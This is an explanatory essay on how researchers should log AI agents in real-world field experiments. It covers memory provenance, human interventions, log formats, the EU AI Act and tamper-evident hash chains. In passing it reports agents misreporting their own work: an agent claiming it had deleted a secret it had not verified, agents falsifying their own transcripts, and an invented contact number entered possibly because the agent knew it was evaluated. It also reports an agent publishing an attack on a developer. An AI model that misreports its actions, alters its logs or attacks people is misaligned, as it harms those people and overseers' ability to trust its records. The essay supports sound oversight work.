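Hagar's framework, TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), records memory and also lets researchers vary it under controlled conditions. It runs on Pi, a small open-source scaffold that has also served as the base for OpenClaw. TRACE splits memory into four stages:

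- Contents are the stored records themselves.
- Retrieval determines which records the scaffold selects for a given turn.
- Representation is how the scaffold turns those records into text.
- Delivery is how the text reaches the model, for example in the system prompt, in a hidden message, through a memory tool or in a file.

These stages help locate a mistake. If the shop's agent quotes the wrong price, the note itself may be wrong, or the search may have missed a newer note. The scaffold may also have cut off the price list halfway or left it in a file that the agent never opened.

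TRACE logs each time the scaffold selects a memory, turns it into text, inserts it into the context or changes it. It also logs the contexts, requests, tool calls and changes to any file in the workspace. The agent cannot see the logging software.

Hagar used TRACE to test whether a short memory about a user changes which sources an agent cites. Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent had either no memory or one of nine short memories, given in a hidden message just before the question. Hagar ran each combination of model, memory condition and question ten times, for a total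 of 3,000 trials.

Memories that named a publisher the user likes to read made the agent more likely to cite that publisher among its first three sources, by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and 39 points for right-leaning ones. With a right-leaning publisher, the share rose from 24% to 78% for both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A memory that the user is a Republican had a smaller effect, roughly equal to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A memory that the user is a Democrat had no clear effect.

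Another memory described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers that cited the articles with false claims by 6.3 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without a memory, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. The count includes answers that cited an article to criticize it, so the increase doesn't show that Opus endorsed the claims.

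Hagar also tested a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. It had no detectable effect when averaged across the models, which suggests that the other memories had an effect because of their content.

In the trials with right-leaning publishers, each of the five questions had its own publisher, for example Fox News for the one about the Senate majority. Across the five questions, GPT-6 Astra placed that publisher among its first three sources in 78% of its answers. If someone published these trials without the hidden messages, readers would probably conclude that the model favours these publishers, and they couldn't tell from the questions, search results or answers that they were wrong.

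The experiment provides less evidence about how memory affects a month-long run. Each memory was a sentence or two, and each trial had a single question. Hagar also turned off compaction and did not let the agent edit its memory. In the shop, one sentence among thousands of words of notes might matter less. But the shop's agent writes new notes based on old ones, so a mistake could spread in a way this experiment could not measure.

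### A false note in the pottery shop

Suppose the shop's scaffold keeps daily notes and a long-term memory file, as OpenClaw does, and includes the long-term file in every request. On day 19 a customer asks whether her copper-glazed bowl can go in the dishwasher, and the agent tells her that it can. Three days later she writes that the glaze is ruined. The relevant entries in the log are these:

```
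day 6    step 1121   email from the potter
                     "Blue is fine in the dishwasher. Copper is hand-wash only."
day 6    step 1188   save before compaction; agent adds to daily notes
                     + "Potter: glazes are fine in the dishwasher."
day 9    step 1800   background process adds to MEMORY.md, line 14
                     + "All our glazes are dishwasher safe (source: potter)."
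day 19   step 3702   request includes MEMORY.md, line 14; no memory search
                     reply: "Yes, your copper bowl is dishwasher safe."
day 22   step 4310   agent rereads the potter's email and edits line 14
                     - "All our glazes are dishwasher safe (source: potter)."
                     + "Blue is dishwasher safe. Copper is hand-wash only."
```

A reader can trace the error backwards from the reply. The saved request for step 3702 includes line 14, so the agent's answer matched its memory. The change log shows that the background process wrote this line on day 9, based on a note from day 6. The agent wrote that note just before compaction and left out the exception for copper. The potter's email, still in the full transcript, was correct, so the error began with the agent's careless note. The background process made it worse on day 9 by writing "all".

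Someone with only the final memory would probably blame the answer on day 19. The copy from day 30 contains the correct advice about copper, so the agent would seem to have known this and told the customer the opposite. A record of only the latest write, like OpenClaw's, would point to day 22 at the earliest.

The false line was in about 2,500 requests before the agent corrected it. The team can search the replies from those steps for the word "dishwasher" to find and warn any other customers who got the same advice.

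## Recording outside events and human interventions

On day 15, after the customer with the cracked bowl sent her second email, a team member noticed that the payment company was still holding her $38 refund, logged in to its website and released the money. An hour later, the agent looked up the refund, found that it had gone through and wrote to tell her. Anyone reading the trajectory would conclude that the agent had solved the problem by itself. The log of model calls and the memory history are both accurate here, but neither records what people did elsewhere.

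### Events around the agent

The team should save every incoming message as it arrived, with its attachments and delivery time, including messages the agent never opened. Otherwise nobody can tell an email the agent ignored from one it never received. These files hold customers' names and addresses, so they need restricted storage from the first day.

The log needs a copy of each web page the agent opens, as it does for links in the agent's memory, along with any screenshot, because a supplier may show another visitor a different page. A stored screenshot can be sharper than the one the model received. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, OpenClaw by default shrinks images to at most 1,200 pixels on a side before sending them to the model, but leaves the stored copy unchanged. On a screenshot 2,400 pixels wide, a reader might easily make out a minimum order in small print that the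 model received at half the size.

The shop's accounts can change without any action by the agent. The payment company might lower the refund limit, or a marketplace might suspend a listing. A daily export of balances, settings and permissions shows when such changes happened to within a day. The program that watches the memory folder can also watch other shared files.

Outages are easy to miss because a log of messages doesn't record them. If no customer writes between 9:00 and 13:00 on day 8, the morning may have been quiet or the email service may have been down. A small program could send a test email every ten minutes to a separate mailbox on the same service and record whether it arrives. An outage can also delay the scaffold's scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* explains that recurring jobs missed while the software was offline run when it comes back, unless the team turns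 this off. A stock check due at 9:00 might run at 13:05, which would look odd to a reader who didn't know about the outage.

### Clocks and the order of events

An incoming message has three timestamps worth recording: when it was sent, when the scaffold received it and when it first entered the model's context. Suppose a customer emails at 10:00 to cancel an order, but the scaffold doesn't check for email until 10:30. If the agent ships the order at 10:20, it hasn't ignored the cancellation, because the email hasn't entered its context yet.

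The recorded order of events also depends on whether the clocks agree. Say the email service stamps a cancellation at 10:00:05, and the scaffold's log shows the agent buying the shipping label at 10:00:15. If the scaffold's clock is 20 seconds fast, the agent bought the label at 9:59:55, before the customer cancelled. If each clock may be wrong by up to *e* seconds, readers can't tell from timestamps less than 2*e* seconds apart which of two events came first.

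The team should set its computers to correct their clocks automatically against public time servers, and log the measured error once a day. It should record all timestamps in UTC, since a bank statement may use a different time zone from the scaffold. A single logging program should also number events as they reach it, so that the order of arrival is clear even if a clock jumps.

### Setting the agent's report against an outside record

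In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent owned by someone else, then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually reset its local email client and announced that it had reset the account. Shapira and colleagues call this response disproportionate and say the agent made no solid check that the secret was gone. They also report several cases in which agents claimed to have finished a task when the state of the system did not match the claim.

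A missing tool result is another reason to check records outside the log. OpenClaw can put a placeholder in the context where the result should be, but its documentation warns that the placeholder does not prove the tool never ran. For example, a refund may well have reached the customer even if the log has no result for it.

The outside record should come straight from whoever keeps it. An agent's summary of a bank statement is still the agent's version of events, so a team member or a separate program should download the original. The equivalent for an email is the mail server's delivery record, and for an order of clay it is the supplier's invoice and a photo of what arrived.

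The team can then match the two lists line by line, in both directions. Suppose the shop's log contains 31 refund requests totalling $1,140, while the payment company's ledger shows 32 refunds totalling $1,178. The extra $38 could be a retry that went through twice or a refund that someone on the team made by hand, and the ledger may not show which.

### What started each action

OpenClaw's *Automations* lists several triggers that can start a run of the model: schedules, programs that watch for a condition, messages from other software and new mail in a Gmail inbox. People and other agents can also start a run. For each trigger, the log should record its type, source, exact text and time.

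An agent's chat history can hide what triggered its actions. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a scaffold that, by default, woke the agent every 30 minutes with a fixed prompt in the form of a user message. The prompt told the model to read a checklist, `HEARTBEAT.md`, and follow it strictly. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a set phrase that OpenClaw discarded. The chat history hid both the prompt and these routine replies, although the underlying transcript could keep them. If a person added "check the glaze stock" to the checklist, and the timer woke the agent at 3 a.m. the next day and it emailed a supplier, the email would seem unprompted in the chat history. A person could also trigger a heartbeat at any time with one command.

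OpenClaw has since retired the separate heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that an upgrade turns each heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt and run history, and that a new installation gets a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes. A team that upgraded halfway through an experiment would have to look for its triggers in two places and copy them out in time, because OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for only seven days and the sessions of isolated jobs for 24 hours by default. By the end of the pottery shop's month, about three weeks of run history would be gone.

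Counting the user messages in a transcript won't show how often people intervened. The heartbeat prompt was a user message, and OpenClaw also stores messages between agents under the role "user" because model providers expect that format. It adds a label and a separate field to identify which agent sent the message, but a script that reads only the role would count both heartbeat prompts and agent messages as human instructions.

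People may start far more of an agent's actions than its public activity suggests. Shapira and colleagues write that humans initiated most of the actions in their study, even though the agents had heartbeats and scheduled jobs. The scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on 10 February 2026. Before then, most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. The team also spent several days refining an instruction to check email and respond when appropriate, which later ran on its own. The agent had kept answering the same messages until the team limited it to unread ones.

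The immediate trigger is often not the origin of the idea, so the log should allow a reader to follow the chain back. On day 21 the shop's agent offers a discount to 12 past customers:

```
action        step 4079, day 21, 09:30: discount email to 12 past customers
started by    scheduled job "Proactive check", due 09:30, not forced
instruction   checklist, line 4: "Look for ways to win back past customers."
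line 4 from   J. (team), day 18, 17:12, after a week of low sales
```

The agent chose the discount, the customers and the wording for the marketing campaign, but J. had the idea three days earlier. A press release saying that the agent launched the campaign on its own initiative would therefore be wrong.

### Guessing at human involvement from posting times

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and quickly became famous. Agents there debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. People could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent, but the public data did not show whether a post was initiated by the agent, its user or an outsider.

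Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work this out from the timing. Moltbook's instructions told OpenClaw agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person would prompt it at odd moments. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the mean time between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. Perfectly regular posting gives 0. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced.

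The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify. Li also traced six viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. One of them, agents' talk of "my human", echoed wording in the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent.

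Irregular timing has other causes, though. An agent that checks the site every four hours might find nothing worth posting for a day, leaving gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours between five posts. The mean gap is 10 hours and the standard deviation is about 10.4, so the CoV is 1.04. Li's rule would classify this agent as human-influenced even though no human intervened. *Autoreflection* (2026) also lists replies to mentions, rate limits and a laptop that someone has shut down as causes, and concludes that irregular posting is only weak evidence of a human author.

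*Form Without Function* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same measure. Among 100 of Moltbook's most active agents, 99 acted at irregular intervals, with a median gap below four minutes. The paper takes this as a strong sign of automation, because people don't post that fast. It counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, irregular timing alone cannot identify a human.

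Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence, because a person may have written the instructions that the timer delivers. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a timer started sessions for OpenClaw agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week. Every session followed the same seven steps, starting with an instruction to reply to comments on the agent's posts. An outsider might have taken those replies for spontaneous friendliness. The team also restarted sessions by hand when they ran into server limits, sometimes at a different frequency. Those restarts would have disturbed the timing without anyone telling an agent what to write.

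Li's main test of the method used an outage. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents run by people came back first. But Li also reports that regular posting rose from 9.2% to 47.9% of active accounts after the restart, and explains this by saying that timer-driven agents resumed before the people did, which contradicts the first conclusion. And since every agent needed a person to reconnect it, an agent's early return mainly shows that its owner was paying attention. The length of the outage is also uncertain, because Li gives it as 44 hours but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart.

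The study gives good reason to doubt that the famous posts were spontaneous. Its 54.8% figure is much less well supported, because Li had no posts of known origin to check it against. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* also appears to misstate the figure. It cites a Tsinghua University study, evidently Li's, as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots. Li classified accounts rather than activity, and the 54.8% includes real agents whose owners prompted them.

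The Shamblog's author had rejected code that an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted to a Python library, and the agent's account then published an attack on him. The Shamblog used public timestamps to establish that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person probably did not type everything, but could still have sent the agent one message shortly before the attack. The anonymous operator later said that the agent ran on scheduled reminders and that their own messages were mostly short, such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack, although their statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not".

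The blog's author had no activity logs beyond those on the code-sharing site GitHub and so could only estimate the odds: 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent. A saved copy of the operator's messages could have replaced most of this guesswork.

### What counts as a human intervention

A human intervention is any act by the experimenters during a run that changes what the agent can do, what it knows or what it does next. Helpful, trivial and unavoidable acts all count, because readers can judge whether an act was any of these only if it is in the log.

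| Act during the run | Intervention? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the scaffold after a crash | Yes | What the agent lost, and how long it was down |
| Solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots | Yes | The site, and whether the agent asked |
| Approving or refusing a purchase | Yes, even if the answer is always yes | The request and the answer |
| Giving a hint or answering a question | Yes | The exact words |
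| Editing a prompt, checklist or memory file | Yes | The text before and after |
| Silently repairing a file, account or payment | Yes | What changed, and whether the agent could tell |
| Reading the log | No, unless the reader then acts | Who was watching, and how often |
| A customer's reply | No, unless the team asked for it | The message, as an outside event |

Silent repairs are the easiest to lose, because the agent may never learn of them. The person who makes one may also think of it as tidying up and not as part of the experiment. Here is the entry for the released refund:

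```
intervention         7
time                 day 15, 15:40:10 to 15:41:30
person               J. (team)
trigger              customer's second email, seen in the daily check
exact content        clicked "Release" on refund R-501 on the payment
                     company's website; sent nothing to the agent
reason               customer had waited three days
allowed in advance   no: the rules permit help with payments only if
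                     the agent asks for it
```

The last field requires the team to write its rules before the run starts, because afterwards almost any act can seem like an obvious exception. J. should fill in the form straight away, since by day 30 nobody will remember the exact words of a hint. On days without an intervention, the team should write "none" so that a blank day means a missing entry. The team can then compare the forms with each account's login records. It can also check them against OpenClaw's logs, which already record requests that administrators make through the agent to change or run scheduled jobs.

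Changes to the scaffold need dated entries too, with the old and new versions, the reason and the exact difference in the code. For example:

```
day 9, 11:20   shop-agent 1.4.1 -> 1.4.2   by J.
               email search returns 50 results instead of 20
               reason: agent missed older messages from suppliers
```

If the agent starts to answer suppliers more accurately on day 10, a reader without this entry might think it had learned from experience. The February upgrade in *Agents of Chaos* could mislead readers in the same way, because the agents' scheduled jobs became reliable overnight. AI Village publishes a changelog for its scaffold.

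### The App Store experiment

The $1,000 iPhone app mentioned at the start came from CRUX, a project in which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run regular real-world evaluations. They wanted to know whether an agent could get an app, even a simple one, through Apple's review process, which involves a published privacy policy, signing certificates and a series of forms.

The agent ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. It had broad control of a virtual Mac and its own GitHub, Gmail and Apple developer accounts. The team logged its actions, reasoning and screenshots and checked its progress once a day. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it could freely hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs.

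Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and cost $50. Two dry runs, which stopped short of Apple's submission system, exposed faults in the scaffold that the team fixed before the main run. In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple took ten days to approve the app.

Building and submitting the app cost about $25. Nearly all the rest of the $1,000 went on checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues write that they changed nothing in OpenClaw beyond the prompt and the agent's access to the computer, but in a footnote they mention a sub-agent that verified the agent's work and woke it every five minutes instead of every 30. That comes to about 2,900 checks over ten days. They call this change minor, and it may have been easy to program, but it greatly increased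 the cost. Partway through, the agent began to use sub-agents and shorter memory files without being told to, and the running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour.

People stepped in five times:

- They dealt with a two-factor login prompt, which Apple prevents software from approving.
- They logged in to the Apple developer account.
- They restarted OpenClaw after it crashed.
- They approved the app's release, as Apple's policy required.
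- They gave a hint when the agent could not find login details that it already had.

Kapoor and colleagues count only the hint as avoidable. A team member suggested that the agent reuse the earlier login details and complete the two-factor check. The agent searched its memory, found an access key in a hidden folder instead, and went back to monitoring the review without logging in. A reader could not know from an entry such as "helped with login" that the team member only made a suggestion and that the agent only partly followed it.

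The result sounds more or less autonomous depending on what one counts:

| Counting rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Every human intervention during the run | 5 |
| Leaving out what Apple required | 2 |
| Also leaving out the crash | 1 |
| Errors by the agent in the submission process, whether or not anyone stepped in | 2 |

The right rule for counting interventions depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model can handle the submission process, it seems fair to ignore a crash in the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues also warned Apple that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way, and Apple's requirements matter a great deal for that claim. A spammer could skip the approval step but would probably still need a person for the two-factor prompt. A rate would be misleading under any rule. Five interventions in ten days is one every two days, but the agent spent almost all of that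 time waiting. The count also leaves out the eight hours of preparation, which took more than ten times as long as the agent's 45 minutes of work.

The second error in the table was an invented phone number, which the agent entered as the contact number on Apple's review form instead of asking the team for one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team found the number only in a later round of log review. Kapoor and colleagues suggest the agent may have invented it because it knew it was being evaluated. If so, the way they measured autonomy may have changed the agent's behaviour, which is a good reason to publish the exact instructions about asking for help.

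For future experiments, the team plans to add monitoring that can catch such actions as they happen. If a monitor had stopped the form and asked a person for the real number, the log would contain six interventions instead of five. The agent would have looked less autonomous only because it was watched more closely, so a count of interventions needs to come with a record of how often people checked.

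## Choosing a log format and guarding it against alteration

By day 30 the pottery shop has saved requests, memory changes, incoming emails, bank exports and 30 daily intervention forms. An outsider can understand these files only if they follow a documented structure. When every team invents its own structure, readers have to write a new program to parse each release, and one reanalysis of published logs needed 45 such programs. Readers also need reason to believe that nobody changed the files afterwards.

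### Five candidates

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) comes from Harbor, a framework for testing agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* presents it as a common format for debugging, viewing and training agents. Harbor can already produce ATIF logs for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and several other agents. The basic unit is a step, which holds either a message to the agent or the agent's reply with its tool calls and their results.

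ATIF is one project's specification, not a formal standard, and its current version is unclear. Harbor's page lists 1.4 as current, NVIDIA's *nat.atif* implements 1.7, and PyPI's *atif*, an independent package from October 2026, implements 1.8. Older files can be invalid under a newer version. For example, a link to a sub-agent's log could rely on a session identifier alone up to version 1.6, but version 1.7 rejects such a link. A team should write the version into every file and keep a copy of the validator it used.

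Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, produces evaluation logs made up of samples. Each sample covers one attempt at one test item and contains a list of events such as model calls, tool calls and approvals. A month in the pottery shop would be one very large sample. The institute maintains the log format as part of the software, but the format has its own version number, which was 2 in early 2026.

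OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for monitoring software, and its conventions for generative AI set standard names for the fields that describe a model call. The basic unit is the span, a timed operation that can have a parent span. Wang and colleagues describe how researchers use these parent links to connect a workflow to its agents, model calls and tool calls. The AI conventions had no stable version in early 2026, so field names could still change. Companies that monitor busy services often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and a team that borrows such a set-up for an experiment has to turn sampling off.

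The other two candidates are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF has not adopted either of these two.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record that an organization could show to an auditor, whichever company's agent it used. Its basic unit is an entry, which can be a message, a tool call, a tool result, a piece of reasoning or a system event. Version 01 dates from 31 August 2026. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log for proving compliance with laws and industry rules. Its basic unit is an audit record of one event. Version 01 expires on 19 February 2027.

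Adoption does not look close. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on auditing agents. Such a session is often the first step towards a working group, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) updated a related draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which is also an individual one. A team that builds on any of these drafts should expect them to change or lapse.

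### What each format has room for

In the table, "extra field" means that the format lets a team add the information but does not define a name or place for it.

| Need | ATIF | Inspect | OpenTelemetry | Conversation record (IETF draft) | Audit trail (IETF draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | One optional name per step | Model requested and model that answered | Model requested and model that answered | One for the session, optional for each reply | One optional name |
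| Exact request | Extra field | Yes, if the team turns on raw logging | Messages, if the team turns this on | Extra field | Hash only |
| Memory state | Extra field | Changes to Inspect's own store | Extra field | Extra field | Extra field |
| Outside events | Extra field | Custom event | Custom event | System event | Extra field |
| Human interventions | Extra field | Approvals and typed input | Custom event | System event | Overrides of an action |
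| Sub-agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nested entries | Separate linked session |
| Redaction marks | Extra field | Extra field | Extra field | Extra field | Marker for a deleted record |

None of the five formats covers everything a field experiment needs. They grew out of benchmarks, software monitoring and compliance, where someone like J. doesn't usually log in to the payment company's website unannounced.

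Sharif's field for overrides comes closest to an intervention log. It records who intervened, why, and what the agent would have done otherwise. This works for a purchase that somebody refused, but not for a hint or for the refund that J. released on day 15. In the case of the refund, J. overrode nothing, and the agent had no alternative action to record.

ATIF has an optional field for the prompt's token IDs. For a team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, this is about as exact as a record of the input can get. Commercial providers usually don't return token IDs, so a team that uses one would have to save the request as a separate file and link to it.

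The format from Birkholz and colleagues lets a log mark reasoning as encrypted, but it has no label for summarized reasoning and no redaction marks. Another IETF draft would place these records inside vCon, a container format for conversations that has its own redaction procedures.

### The refund step in ATIF

Here is how the shop could write its refund step in ATIF, with everything that has no official place under `extra`:

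```
{"step_id": 2904,
 "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:06:31Z",
 "source": "agent",
 "model_name": "claude-opus-4-8",
 "reasoning_effort": "high",
 "reasoning_content": "The order is real and recent. Policy allows a refund.",
 "message": "I've refunded the $38. Next I'll email the customer.",
 "tool_calls": [{
   "tool_call_id": "c1",
   "function_name": "refund",
   "arguments": {"order": 1172, "amount": 38.00, "currency": "USD"},
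   "extra": {"attempts": 2}}],
 "observation": {"results": [{
   "source_call_id": "c1",
   "content": "held_for_review, R-501"}]},
 "extra": {
   "shop_step": 2317,
   "model_requested": "claude-fable-5",
   "temperature": "not available",
   "reasoning_form": "summary",
   "request_file": "2317-request.json",
   "memory_hash": "77d0..."}}
```

The step has two numbers because ATIF also counts each message to the agent as a step, so its step numbers are higher than the scaffold's. The temperature has to be marked "not available" rather than left blank because Harbor's export omits empty fields by default.

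The weakness of extra fields is that every team names them differently. ATIF gives each step only one timestamp, so NVIDIA stores start and end times under `extra` in its own layout. A program written for NVIDIA's files would not find the start and end times in the shop's. Wang and colleagues caution that logs with the same structure don't necessarily mean the same thing. Even `model_name` could refer to the model requested or the one that answered. A team should publish a short list that defines each extra field and any ambiguous standard field.

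A validator can't confirm that a log is complete. Harbor's validator checks that steps run in sequence from 1 and that every tool result belongs to a call, among other rules. The model's name is optional, so a file without one passes. A file would also pass if someone had removed 500 steps and renumbered the rest.

Compaction can duplicate steps in a log. In a sample ATIF file from the Go programming language project, the conversation that produced a summary has its own trajectory, which starts with steps copied from the main one. A flag marks the copies, and anyone who counts the shop's refunds without checking it could count some twice.

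### Shortened copies and lost details

Letta's *Trajectory* (2026) introduces a format that shortens logs so that Letta's agents, which learn from past sessions, use fewer tokens reading them. The format drops encrypted reasoning, duplicated data and the scaffold's bookkeeping, and it cuts long tool results by default. It shrank a set of Claude Code sessions from 951,115 tokens to 170,934, and a set of Codex sessions from about 3.9 million to 730,000.

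This design suits its purpose, but it would make the shop's only record unreliable. The cut could remove the better clay offer on line 350 of the supplier's price list, and a rerun of the refund step may need the encrypted blocks. In Letta's sample, the model's name appears only in the first record, so readers would credit the refund to Fable 5. A shortened copy is still useful for skimming a month of work if the full log is kept elsewhere and the copy is clearly labeled.

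Letta describes ATIF as a format for full-fidelity replay, yet the same Codex sessions took up about 40% fewer tokens in ATIF than in Codex's own files. Much of the difference may be duplication in Codex's files, but some may be information that ATIF leaves out, and token counts alone can't distinguish the two.

Conversion in the other direction also loses information. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* explains that an agent can resume from another agent's ATIF file, but that the conversion may omit system messages, images and details specific to one agent. An agent can load its own log in the native format without loss. Neither method restores the files the agent was working on.

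For the pottery shop, it is probably best to treat the raw requests and responses as the master copy and produce an ATIF version for readers. Memory changes, outside events and interventions can go into separate files, all numbered by the same logging program. A team that already works in Inspect has little reason to switch. Arize's *Import ATIF Trajectories* describes a converter from ATIF to OpenTelemetry, so ATIF logs can also be used with monitoring tools. The rollout cards that Masters and colleagues propose can accompany a log in any of these formats.

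### What the law asks for

Both IETF drafts cite the European Union's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help with spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match. It doesn't require logs to include prompts, memory or reasoning.

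The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. Selling bowls and answering email aren't on it, but an agent that runs a whole business may also do something that is. The Stockholm café's agent, for example, advertised for staff, and the list covers systems that target job advertisements or filter applications. Calling the project research may not help, because the Act's exemption for research before a product's release does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

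The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for those uses, until December 2027 at the latest, so a team should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act rather than rely on the drafts. Sharif's August revision still gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application. It also describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognized standards, but that paragraph lists the purposes the logs must serve.

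Birkholz and colleagues list ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, as a draft international standard, so it was still unfinished at the end of August 2026. Sharif describes it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but this appears to be a mistake, since the draft's title refers to logging.

A log can satisfy these rules and still be nearly useless for research. A legal audit log is meant to let an authority or customer check whether an organization kept control of its system. It records who did what and whether they were allowed to, with as little personal data as possible. Researchers mostly want the content, including parts that seemed irrelevant at the time.

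Sharif's format prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the audit record, so the refund would appear as a tool name, a time, an outcome and a hash of the amount and order number. A team that needs the actual text must store it in a separate system. If somebody deletes that text after six months, the audit trail will still prove that the shop made a refund, but nobody will be able to tell why the agent granted it.

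Hashes also protect privacy less than Sharif suggests. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse them to recover the data, which is true of a long email, but a refund under $1,000 has fewer than 100,000 possible amounts. Anyone who knows the order number can use a laptop to hash every possibility in about a second and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long, secret random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing it.

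Sharif's rule that high-risk systems must write a log record before and after any action that moves money is worth borrowing for research. If the shop's scaffold crashed halfway through a refund, the first record would show what the scaffold had been about to do.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An August 2026 investigation found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team may also be tempted to alter an embarrassing step before publication. Protecting the log takes several measures, each covering a weakness in the others.

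The first safeguard is to record events where the agent cannot alter them. The shop can route every request to the model provider through a small relay program on a separate machine, which copies the request and the response before passing them on. The agent has no password for that machine. Sharif allows agents with weak identity checks to write their own logs but acknowledges that such logs are weaker evidence.

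Wang and colleagues distinguish recording inside the agent's software from intercepting traffic at its boundaries. The log from a relay that intercepts traffic is harder to falsify, but it omits anything that never crosses the boundary, such as a memory search that found an old note and discarded it. The shop needs both, and it needs to send the internal log off the machine as quickly as possible.

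Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is true of the program, but the people who run it might have such an incentive, since in a field experiment they usually hope for an interesting result.

The second measure is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted for a set period. Large cloud providers sell it. Some versions let an administrator lift the protection, so a team should state which version it used. Append-only storage also makes it hard to delete a customer's data if she asks, so it is better to keep names and messages in a separate store and put only their salted hashes in the permanent log.

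### A hash chain over three entries

A hash chain makes later changes visible by including in each entry the hash of the entry before. Sharif gives the formula

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

The logger writes the previous record in a fixed layout called JCS. It then computes the record's SHA-256 hash, a number that changes if even one character of the record changes, and writes it as 64 letters and digits. Without the fixed layout, opening and saving the file could look like tampering, because one program might save the amount as 38.00 and another as 38.

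Here are three entries from day 12, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
entry 1   14:06:36   agent requests a refund of $38 for order 1172
                     prev_hash: none
                     (hash of this entry: 9c41...)

entry 2   14:07:07   payment company holds the refund for review
                     prev_hash: 9c41...
                     (hash of this entry: e07b...)

entry 3   14:07:24   agent emails the customer that her refund is coming
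                     prev_hash: e07b...
                     (hash of this entry: 52da...)
```

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "payment company pays the refund". Its hash becomes, say, b318, but entry 3 still contains e07b. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 9c41.

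Sharif requires a verifier to flag any mismatch as tampering. That seems too strong, since a damaged disk or a bug in the logger could also cause a mismatch. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not who changed it or why.

Sharif also requires that timestamps never go backwards, which can cause trouble with outside events. A customer's email often reaches the scaffold after the log already holds entries with timestamps later than the time she sent it. The shop should use the arrival time for the chain and keep the sending time in another field.

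A hash chain by itself offers little protection against someone who controls the whole file. That person can change entry 2, put its new hash into entry 3, recompute entry 3's hash, and continue to the end of the month. A computer can do this in seconds, and the resulting chain is valid. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because every remaining hash still matches. If the shop went badly wrong on day 29, someone could delete the last two days without breaking the chain.

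### Outside timestamps and signatures

The remedy is to give the newest hash to someone else regularly. Every night, the shop can send it to a time-stamping authority, a service that returns the hash with the current time and its signature. The authority never receives the log. Because each hash depends on all the entries before it, one hash covers the whole run up to that night.

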